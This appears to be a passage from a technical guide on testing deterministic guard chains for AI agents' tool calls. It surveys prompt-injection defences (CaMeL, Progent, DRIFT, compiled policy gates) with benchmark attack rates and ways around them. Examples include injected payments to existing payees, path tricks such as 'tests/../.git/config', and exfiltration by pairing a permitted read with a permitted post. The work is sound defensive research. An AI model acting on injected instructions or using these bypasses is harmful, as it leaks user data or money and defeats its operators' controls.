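`outcome` returns the verdict, the stage and the reason. The stand-in for the name check could ignore case, so that call 3 gets through. This test fails for two stages, `parse` and `open_files`, when it runs on the ten calls alone, because none of them contains malformed JSON or involves a file that changes after the check. To cover `parse`, the suite needs a call with a duplicate field. To cover the protection in `open_files`, a test can call `contain`, replace a directory with a link, and then call `open_files`. This reproduces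 the race without depending on timing.

Gupta used the same idea to build test cases for a framework with three layers of checks. Of the 55 cases, 30 contain a fault that only one layer can detect, ten for each layer, and the other 25 are correct behaviour. The three layers together judged every case correctly, while each layer alone got 35 right. Removing any one layer would therefore let ten faults through. Real faults often violate several rules at once, so these numbers don't predict how much each layer would catch in use. But because only one layer can detect each test fault, a missed fault immediately identifies the broken layer.

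**Generated paths.** Hand-written cases cover only the tricks that somebody thought of. A program can try far more by combining a few path components in every possible way:

```python
PARTS = ["tests", "shared", "docs", "new", "work_keys",
         "deploy.key", "notes.txt", "..", ".", ""]

def test_containment():
    for length in range(1, 5):
        for parts in itertools.product(PARTS, repeat=length):
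            assert "OUTSIDE" not in read("/".join(parts))
```

The test creates a small directory tree in which every file outside the workspace contains the word OUTSIDE, then checks that no read returns that word. Checking contents is better than comparing paths, because a path comparison could repeat the guard's own mistake. The test loops over 11,110 paths. Random strings would be much less useful, because they almost never name an existing file.

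The schema rejects the 30% of these paths that begin with a dot or a slash, so the team should also run the test on `contain` alone and open its result with ordinary file functions. For writes, the test can check that nothing outside the workspace has changed. A chain that refuses every call would also satisfy the property, which is one reason to include legitimate calls.

The test directory tree needs real symbolic links. In the Zoo Code fix, the contributor reported that a new test covered links whose target doesn't exist. An automated reviewer found that the test's link pointed to an existing directory and that the code still lacked the correction for missing targets, so the test passed despite the fault.

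For every stage, a test should make an inner function raise an exception and confirm that `handle` refuses the call and the tool doesn't run. The Zoo Code fix did this for one case by replacing the function that resolves paths with one that reports a permission error. Another test should cover a stage that never finishes and one that returns "allow" just after the time limit, since a badly written dispatcher might still accept the late answer.

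**Legitimate calls** should include awkward ones, such as a file at the top of the workspace, a harmless link, a name with two dots in it and an empty file. Recorded calls from real work are better still. The selection also needs to be broad. On a security benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read but not to write. Success on harmless telecom tasks, which rarely require writing, stayed at about 75%. Across all seven areas, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, a drop that testing only telecom would have missed.

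### Wrongful refusals add up

A guard that wrongly refuses one legitimate call in 200 seems accurate. But a call has to pass every check, and a task consists of many calls. If each of $k$ independent checks wrongly refuses a share $f$ of legitimate calls, the chance that a task of $N$ calls has no wrongful refusal is

$$(1-f)^{kN}$$

With four checks, 0.5% each and 50 calls, this gives $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. On average, such a task meets one wrongful refusal.

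| Wrongful refusals per check | Per call, with four checks | Chance that a 50-call task has none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 98% |

The assumption of independence matters because the first row would rise to 78% if all four checks refused exactly the same calls. Deterministic guards also don't make random mistakes. The example schema refuses every file name with an accent, so a project with French file names would fail constantly while most others would have no problem. An average rate can hide this, so teams should look at wrongful refusals by project and by rule.

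A wrongful refusal doesn't have to end the task. If the model finds another way four times out of five, the chance that the task finishes without getting stuck rises from 37% to about 82%, which is another reason to write helpful refusal messages. Wrongful refusals also affect the limit on attempts, because at 2% per call, an agent reaches 20 refusals after about 1,000 legitimate calls.

Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by its own employees. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same feature on deliberately ambiguous administration tasks, where the reviewer blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions (19.8%), according to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The rate depends heavily on the kind of work, so a team can't use either figure as an estimate for its own agent.

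Measuring a low false-refusal rate takes many calls. If a chain wrongly refuses none of $n$ randomly chosen legitimate calls, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% therefore takes about 600 calls, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Gupta's 25 correct cases produced no false alarms, but they weren't a random sample, and Gupta doesn't claim that they give a production rate. Even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a rate of up to 11%.

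### What to log

The log should let somebody work out later why the chain reached each verdict. For call 7, an entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "tool": "read_file",
  "arguments": { "path": "shared/deploy.key" },
  "stage": "contain",
  "reason": "path_unavailable",
  "canonical": "/srv/agent/work_keys/deploy.key",
  "policy_version": "2026-10-02",
  "duration_ms": 0.4
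}
```

The log entry must include the canonical path because the link may be gone by the time anyone reads the entry. For `write_file`, logging a hash and the length of the content is usually enough, and it keeps passwords out of the log. Gupta also recommends recording the agent's version, the prompt and model settings, and the tool schema.

The guard has to record a specific reason for each refusal. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), the guard recorded the same reason whether the host had never granted a request or a narrower task rule had excluded it, so the paper had to recompute the cause of all 1,473 refusals from the saved decisions. Of the refused requests, 798 were outside the host's permissions and 675 broke a task rule. A team would respond to these differently, since only the second group might point to a task rule that is too strict.

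Errors in the checks need their own category too. Of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues' system stopped, 72 failed because of faults in the code that connected it to the benchmark. Without a separate label, these would look like violations by the agent.

Each call that runs needs two log entries, one before and one after. If the tool crashes, the second entry is missing, which shows that the outcome is unknown. Chinaei stores a hash of the previous entry in each new one, which makes later changes to the log detectable. The hashes don't reveal that someone has deleted the last entries unless another machine keeps a copy of the latest hash.

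### When to test again

The log makes it much safer to change the rules. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 recorded decisions and got the same verdict each time. A team can also replay its log against a new version of its rules and list every call whose verdict changes. For example, it might find that a stricter path pattern would have blocked 40 legitimate calls last month. The other tests are still necessary because replay covers only past calls and can't show how the agent would have continued after a different verdict.

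| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A rule, a schema or the list of tools | All tests and the replay |
| The code of a tool | All tests for that tool, since a new default can change what an old call does |
| Python, the validator or the operating system | All tests |
| A moved workspace, new links or new mounts | The path tests, on the real machine |
| The model or the system prompt | The measurement of wrongful refusals |

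A new model can't change the chain's verdict on a given call, so the tests of individual stages stay valid. But it may write paths differently or use tools that the old one didn't use, and a chain that rarely blocked work before can start blocking a lot of it.

Gupta warns against automatically updating the expected result to match whatever the chain now does when a test fails after a change, because this erases the difference between an approved change and a new fault. Somebody should review each changed expectation and the reason for it, and the old cases for serious faults should stay in the suite.

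## Calls that pass every check and still do harm

A call can name an approved tool, fit its schema and stay inside the workspace, and still be wrong to run. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent proposes `cancel_reservation` with a valid booking number. The ticket is non-refundable and the customer bought it a month ago, so the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. If the booking system checks only that the reservation exists, it cancels the booking and reports success. Other calls do damage only in combination with a later call.

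### Checking a call against current records

To refuse the cancellation, a guard has to look up the booking:

```python
def check_cancellation(name, arguments, state):
    if name != "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW
    booking = state.bookings[arguments["reservation_id"]]
    if any(flight.flown for flight in booking.flights):
        return REFUSE
    eligible = (
        state.now - booking.created <= timedelta(hours=24)
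        or booking.cancelled_by_airline
        or booking.cabin == "business"
        or booking.insured
    )
    return ALLOW if eligible else REFUSE
```

The conditions follow the policy of the simulated airline in τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. Insurance covers only certain reasons for cancelling, and the customer gives the reason in conversation, where the guard can't verify it. This version therefore allows the cancellation of every insured booking and leaves the model to judge whether the reason is covered. If the booking doesn't exist, the lookup raises an error and the chain refuses the call.

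Database records also have a check-to-use gap, since an employee may change the booking between the check and the cancellation. Both steps should run in one database transaction that locks the record. It's often best to put the rule in the tool itself, so that no call can bypass it. A separate guard makes sense when the team can't change the tool, for instance because another company runs the booking system.

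### Four gates for a simulated airline

Reddy and colleagues tested such guards, which they call gates, on the airline benchmark. Their agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model. The four gates only read the database, and they covered cancellations, baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records the agent hadn't read first. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database in a wrong state with no error from any tool.

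With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs of 50 tasks. A replication with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five trials, up from 8%.

The gates refused at least one call in 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, while the other 24 gained 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting the two groups by size gives the overall gain:

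$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 12.4$$

About ten of the 12.4 points therefore come from tasks in which a gate refused a call, as expected if the refusals caused the improvement. But some of the gain may come from the refusal messages, which told the agent what was wrong. Reddy and colleagues also tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, and the replication used new seeds but the same tasks.

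The gates differed enormously in quality:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

A refusal counts as correct here if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the call. The baggage gate is as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but 40 of its 42 refusals were wrong. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, only removing the cancellation gate lowered success, so most of the headline result comes from that gate. Even correct refusals don't always help the agent finish. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five trials.

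The newer gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. Nobody has replicated this result, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The gates refused a call in 43 of gpt-5.2's 250 runs, so the stronger model still proposed forbidden changes.

Two control experiments found no benefit from the gate. In a simulated shop whose tools enforce their own rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance. On BFCL, a general benchmark for function calling, the gate never refused a call and success stayed about the same. Gates of this kind seem to help where a tool will carry out actions the policy forbids, but Reddy and colleagues could not find a second benchmark with all the properties they needed to test that.

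All these percentages measure task success. The study didn't include an attacker, so it didn't test how well the gates would resist one. The closest case was a task where the simulated customer lies to get a cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the gate checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's claims. But this was one fixed lie, and nobody searched for a way around the gates. An attacker might also find an input that crashes a gate, which would let the call through because these gates fail open.

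### Compiling a written policy into gates

Writing a gate for every sentence of a long policy is slow, and the baggage gate shows how badly it can go. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, use a language model to translate the policy once, before deployment, and ordinary code to enforce the result. Their compiler works in four steps:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should govern. It does this five times, for a majority vote.
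3. Code repairs or rejects rules that could never work.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

A person has to list the conditions and program each one. While the agent works, the gate uses facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's claim that a customer has confirmed a booking does not affect the verdict.

The third step was essential. The shop's policy says to authenticate the customer at the beginning, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The compiler fixes this by removing from each rule any tool that can satisfy the rule's own condition. Other rules read an argument that their tool doesn't have. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 (37%) had a structural defect of this kind, as did 7 of 53 (13%) for the shop. In a separate run without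 the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked. A much larger model made some of the same errors.

These checks can't show whether a rule matches the policy sentence it was compiled from. For a telecom company, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations, where the ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A subtler error got through. An airline's policy says basic economy flights can't be modified but allows cabin upgrades on them, and the compiler made a rule that blocks both. At least four refusals in their audit were wrong for this reason.

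With the gate, the share of the agent's changes that broke the rules in a separate, hand-written checker fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. If the airline policy is read as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover several announced changes, its rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, though it completed somewhat more tasks. Most of the remaining violations concern policy sentences or tools that the compiler missed. A missing rule produces no error, so a team would still have to check the compiled rules against each sentence of the policy.

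Yu and colleagues then compared the airline gate with a language model that reads the conversation and approves or refuses each change:

| | Compiled gate | Model-based verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls by the defence in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |
| Mean time per conversation | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Tasks completed, average over trials | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed in all five trials | 32% | 38% |

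Neither difference in success is statistically significant. Compiling the gate took 40 model calls, done once, which cost $1.02 on a hosted model and nothing in fees on a local one. Each decision then took about three microseconds. With a smaller local model as the verifier, the share of tasks completed in all five trials dropped to 16%. The gate clearly takes less computation to run, but the team built the verifier themselves from a published design. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the team's company hasn't released the compiler.

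### Files that other programs execute

In the example coding agent, `write_file` is allowed to change `tests/test_login.py`, and `run_tests` later executes it. Many other project files cause code to run, such as build scripts, editor settings, and git hooks (scripts that git runs at certain events). The harm may come a day later, when a developer runs the build on a laptop with far more access than the agent had.

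Even a fixed command can be made to run another program. GitLab (2026) reports that repository settings can do this to an ordinary git command, and that an agent with file access can write those settings itself. The example agent's chain wouldn't prevent this. Its schema rejects `.git/config` because of the leading dot but accepts `tests/../.git/config`, and containment passes that path because the file is in the workspace.

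The remedy is to protect certain files inside the workspace, using the canonical path:

```python
PROTECTED = [canonical(p) for p in
             (".git", ".github", "Makefile", "tests/conftest.py")]

def is_protected(path):
    return any(os.path.commonpath([item, path]) == item
               for item in PROTECTED)
```

The `contain` stage can call this function for every write and refuse the call or ask a person. It depends on the rest of the chain to resolve links and to find every path in the call. On systems that ignore case, it should compare files by identity rather than by name. A tool that renames directories needs an extra rule, because moving `tests` would also move the protected `tests/conftest.py`, which the test runner pytest loads automatically.

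Where the work allows it, the team should list the directories that the agent may change, such as `src` and `docs`, instead of listing protected files. A list of protected files misses the scripts of any build system added later.

Neither list makes the tests safe, because this agent must be able to edit and run them. `run_tests` therefore needs a process sandbox that gives test code access to the project and a temporary directory, but not to `work_keys` or the network. This will be awkward in some settings, since a test that needs a database can't reach one unless the team provides it inside the sandbox.

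The sandbox protects only the runs inside it. If a developer pulls the agent's changes and runs the same tests on a laptop, the code has the developer's access. Someone should therefore review the changes before they leave the workspace, or the next machine should use a sandbox too. The guard chain remains necessary for tools that run outside the sandbox and for decisions such as whether the agent may edit a particular test.

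### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

Suppose the example agent gains a tool `post_comment`, which posts to the project's public issue tracker. The workspace contains `data/customers.csv`, which the agent needs for debugging. The checks allow the agent to read that file and to post comments, but by doing one after the other it can publish the customer list. Prompt injection could cause this, or the model might include a few sample rows to explain a bug.

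Network limits help with only part of this. The team can cut the test process off from the network or send its traffic through a proxy that permits a short list of hosts, such as a package registry. This stops test code from sending the file to an unknown server, but `post_comment` can still send it, because the dispatcher makes that connection itself and the issue tracker is an approved destination. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes the same limit in sandboxes, where a leak between two permitted operations never crosses the boundary. The chain has to check the destination of every tool that sends data on the agent's behalf, but that check isn't enough when anyone can read an approved destination.

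Searching the comment for customer names isn't dependable, because the model can rephrase, abbreviate or translate what it read. A cruder rule is harder to evade:

```python
def check_sending(name, arguments, state):
    if name in SENDING_TOOLS and state.has_read_private:
        return REFUSE
    return ALLOW
```

The dispatcher sets `has_read_private` before it returns the contents of a private file to the model. After that, the agent can't post anything for the rest of the session, however it words the comment. The guard still checks one call at a time, but it now takes earlier calls into account. `run_tests` must also set the flag if its output may contain customer data. Reading any file that the agent wrote after it read private data must set the flag too. Otherwise, the agent could copy the list into `notes.txt`, then read the file and post the list in a new session, where the flag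 is clear.

The drawback is that an agent that has read one private file can't even report that all tests pass. Avoiding this requires tracking individual pieces of data.

### Tracking where the destination came from

A guard can also check who chose the recipient. Yu and colleagues tested rules of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads while it works on ordinary tasks. Most of their rules allow a write only if the user named its target. Payments can also go to anyone in the account's transaction history.

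| Setting | Attack success without gate | With gate | Harmless tasks completed without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

In the messaging setting, users ask the agent to do things like summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent finds the article's address by reading messages, as it would find an attacker's address, so the rule blocks both. Adjusting the rule can't separate the two, because it tests only whether the user named the target. Bank customers usually name the recipient, so the rule blocks few legitimate requests in the banking setting.

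In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent an injected payment to somebody already in the customer's transaction history. The benchmark result for banking is still zero successful attacks because the attacker didn't get the money, but the customer lost it. An attacker who could get into the history, for instance by sending the customer a small payment, would also become an approved recipient. Yu and colleagues wrote the four policies themselves, because AgentDojo has none, and designed parts of the compiler with these settings in mind, so results on an unfamiliar application could well be worse.

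### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks every value separately. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For a request to post a summary of the failing tests under issue 12, the program might be:

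```python
log = run_tests()
summary = ask_second_model("Summarise the failures", log)
post_comment(issue=12, text=summary)
```

The first model finishes writing this program before anything has read the log. Text hidden in the log can change what `summary` contains, but it can't add a fourth line to the program or change which issue receives the comment. The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. If the log contains customer data that only the team may see, `summary` gets the same restriction, and the policy for `post_comment` prevents it from being published. A comment that doesn't depend on the log could still be posted, whereas the session-wide flag would have blocked it.

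Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite CaMeL's main result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks solved with no successful injections within its threat model, compared with 84% solved without a defence. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens. The drop in tasks solved depends heavily on the model. According to Yu and colleagues, it ranged from 3 to 32 points across the six configurations in CaMeL's own evaluation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which seems plausible given that range.

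Separating the two models isn't enough by itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies switched off, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. In two of the trials without policies, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The first model wrote a program that carried out any instructions in the file, which gave the file's author control over the tools again.

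All such designs have trouble with requests to act on what a document says. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever a document says, an injected payment instruction in the document looks like part of the task. Labels can also miss information that leaks indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks.

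CaMeL still needs most of the guard chain. Its interpreter checks policies at each tool call, so it replaces the dispatcher and must be the only route to the tools. CaMeL's labels record where a path came from, but not where it leads. If the user asks for `shared/deploy.key` without knowing that it leads to the credentials, the path has a trusted source, and only path containment detects the problem. Adopting CaMeL also means rebuilding the agent around the interpreter. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one benchmark because a generic adapter would have replaced the core of the defence.

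### Progent and DRIFT: rules for a single task

A fixed whitelist has to permit everything any task might need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write narrower rules for each task. If the user asks for a summary of unread emails, the rules allow the agent to read email but not send it. A rule can also restrict arguments, for example to one recipient. Progent refuses any call that matches no rule, and it requires little or no change to the agent's program.

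The agent often learns only during the task which tools it needs, so the model may propose new rules after reading a tool's result. This creates an opening for injected text. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow. Progent uses a solver, a program that decides logical statements, to check whether the new rules $P'$ satisfy

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An update that only removes permissions takes effect immediately. Any other update needs approval, so a manipulated model can't extend its own permissions unnoticed. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

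Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark, Progent lowered the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs they approved every extension automatically, to simulate a careless user. The low rates therefore come mainly from the rules the model wrote, because the solver's warnings never led to a refusal. A user who reads the requests should do better, but with some interruptions.

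Other studies measured larger drops in task completion. When Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with a small open model, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Their own attack, written to deceive the model that updates the rules, succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, though it may simply have been weak. In the banking tests by Yu and colleagues, Progent reduced attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A rule derived from that request can't specify the recipient, so an injected account number passed the check.

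Progent expresses its rules in JSON Schema, so they can't check where a path leads. The fixed guards should run alongside these rules, and a call should go through only if both allow it, so that a generated rule can't permit something the team has forbidden. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one product.

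*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a planned sequence of tool calls with a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from the plan, the system always allows calls to tools that only read data. If a tool changes data or contacts somebody, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request. Another model removes suspicious instructions from tool results before they reach the agent.

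Adding these parts one at a time shows what each contributes. The plan alone cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.1%, but the completion of harmless tasks fell from 63.6% to 43.2%. Allowing departures restored completion to 58.5% and let attack success rise to 5.4%. Filtering the tool results then brought attacks down to 1.4%, with 57.3% of tasks completed. Li and colleagues also compared the systems on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini for all of them:

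| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 48.3% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 35.4% | 6.09 million |
| Progent | 9.4% | 45.6% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 1.4% | 50.9% | 2.37 million |

DRIFT has the best balance in its developers' own test. But it relies on language models for the difficult decisions, so its verdicts on departures from the plan aren't guards in the strict sense. It also allows every read, so an agent could read a private file that the plan never mentioned and put the contents in a message that the plan does include. DRIFT needs path containment to limit which files the agent can read, and fixed rules to block calls that should never be allowed.

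All of these systems did poorly on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks from some of the same researchers, and CaMeL completed none of the tasks. The published attack success rates may also be too low, because they mostly come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Narisetty and colleagues note that twelve earlier defences, which worked on the prompt or the model, had looked strong on such fixed tests, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Deterministic checks are probably harder to defeat, but few people have yet attacked these systems as persistently.
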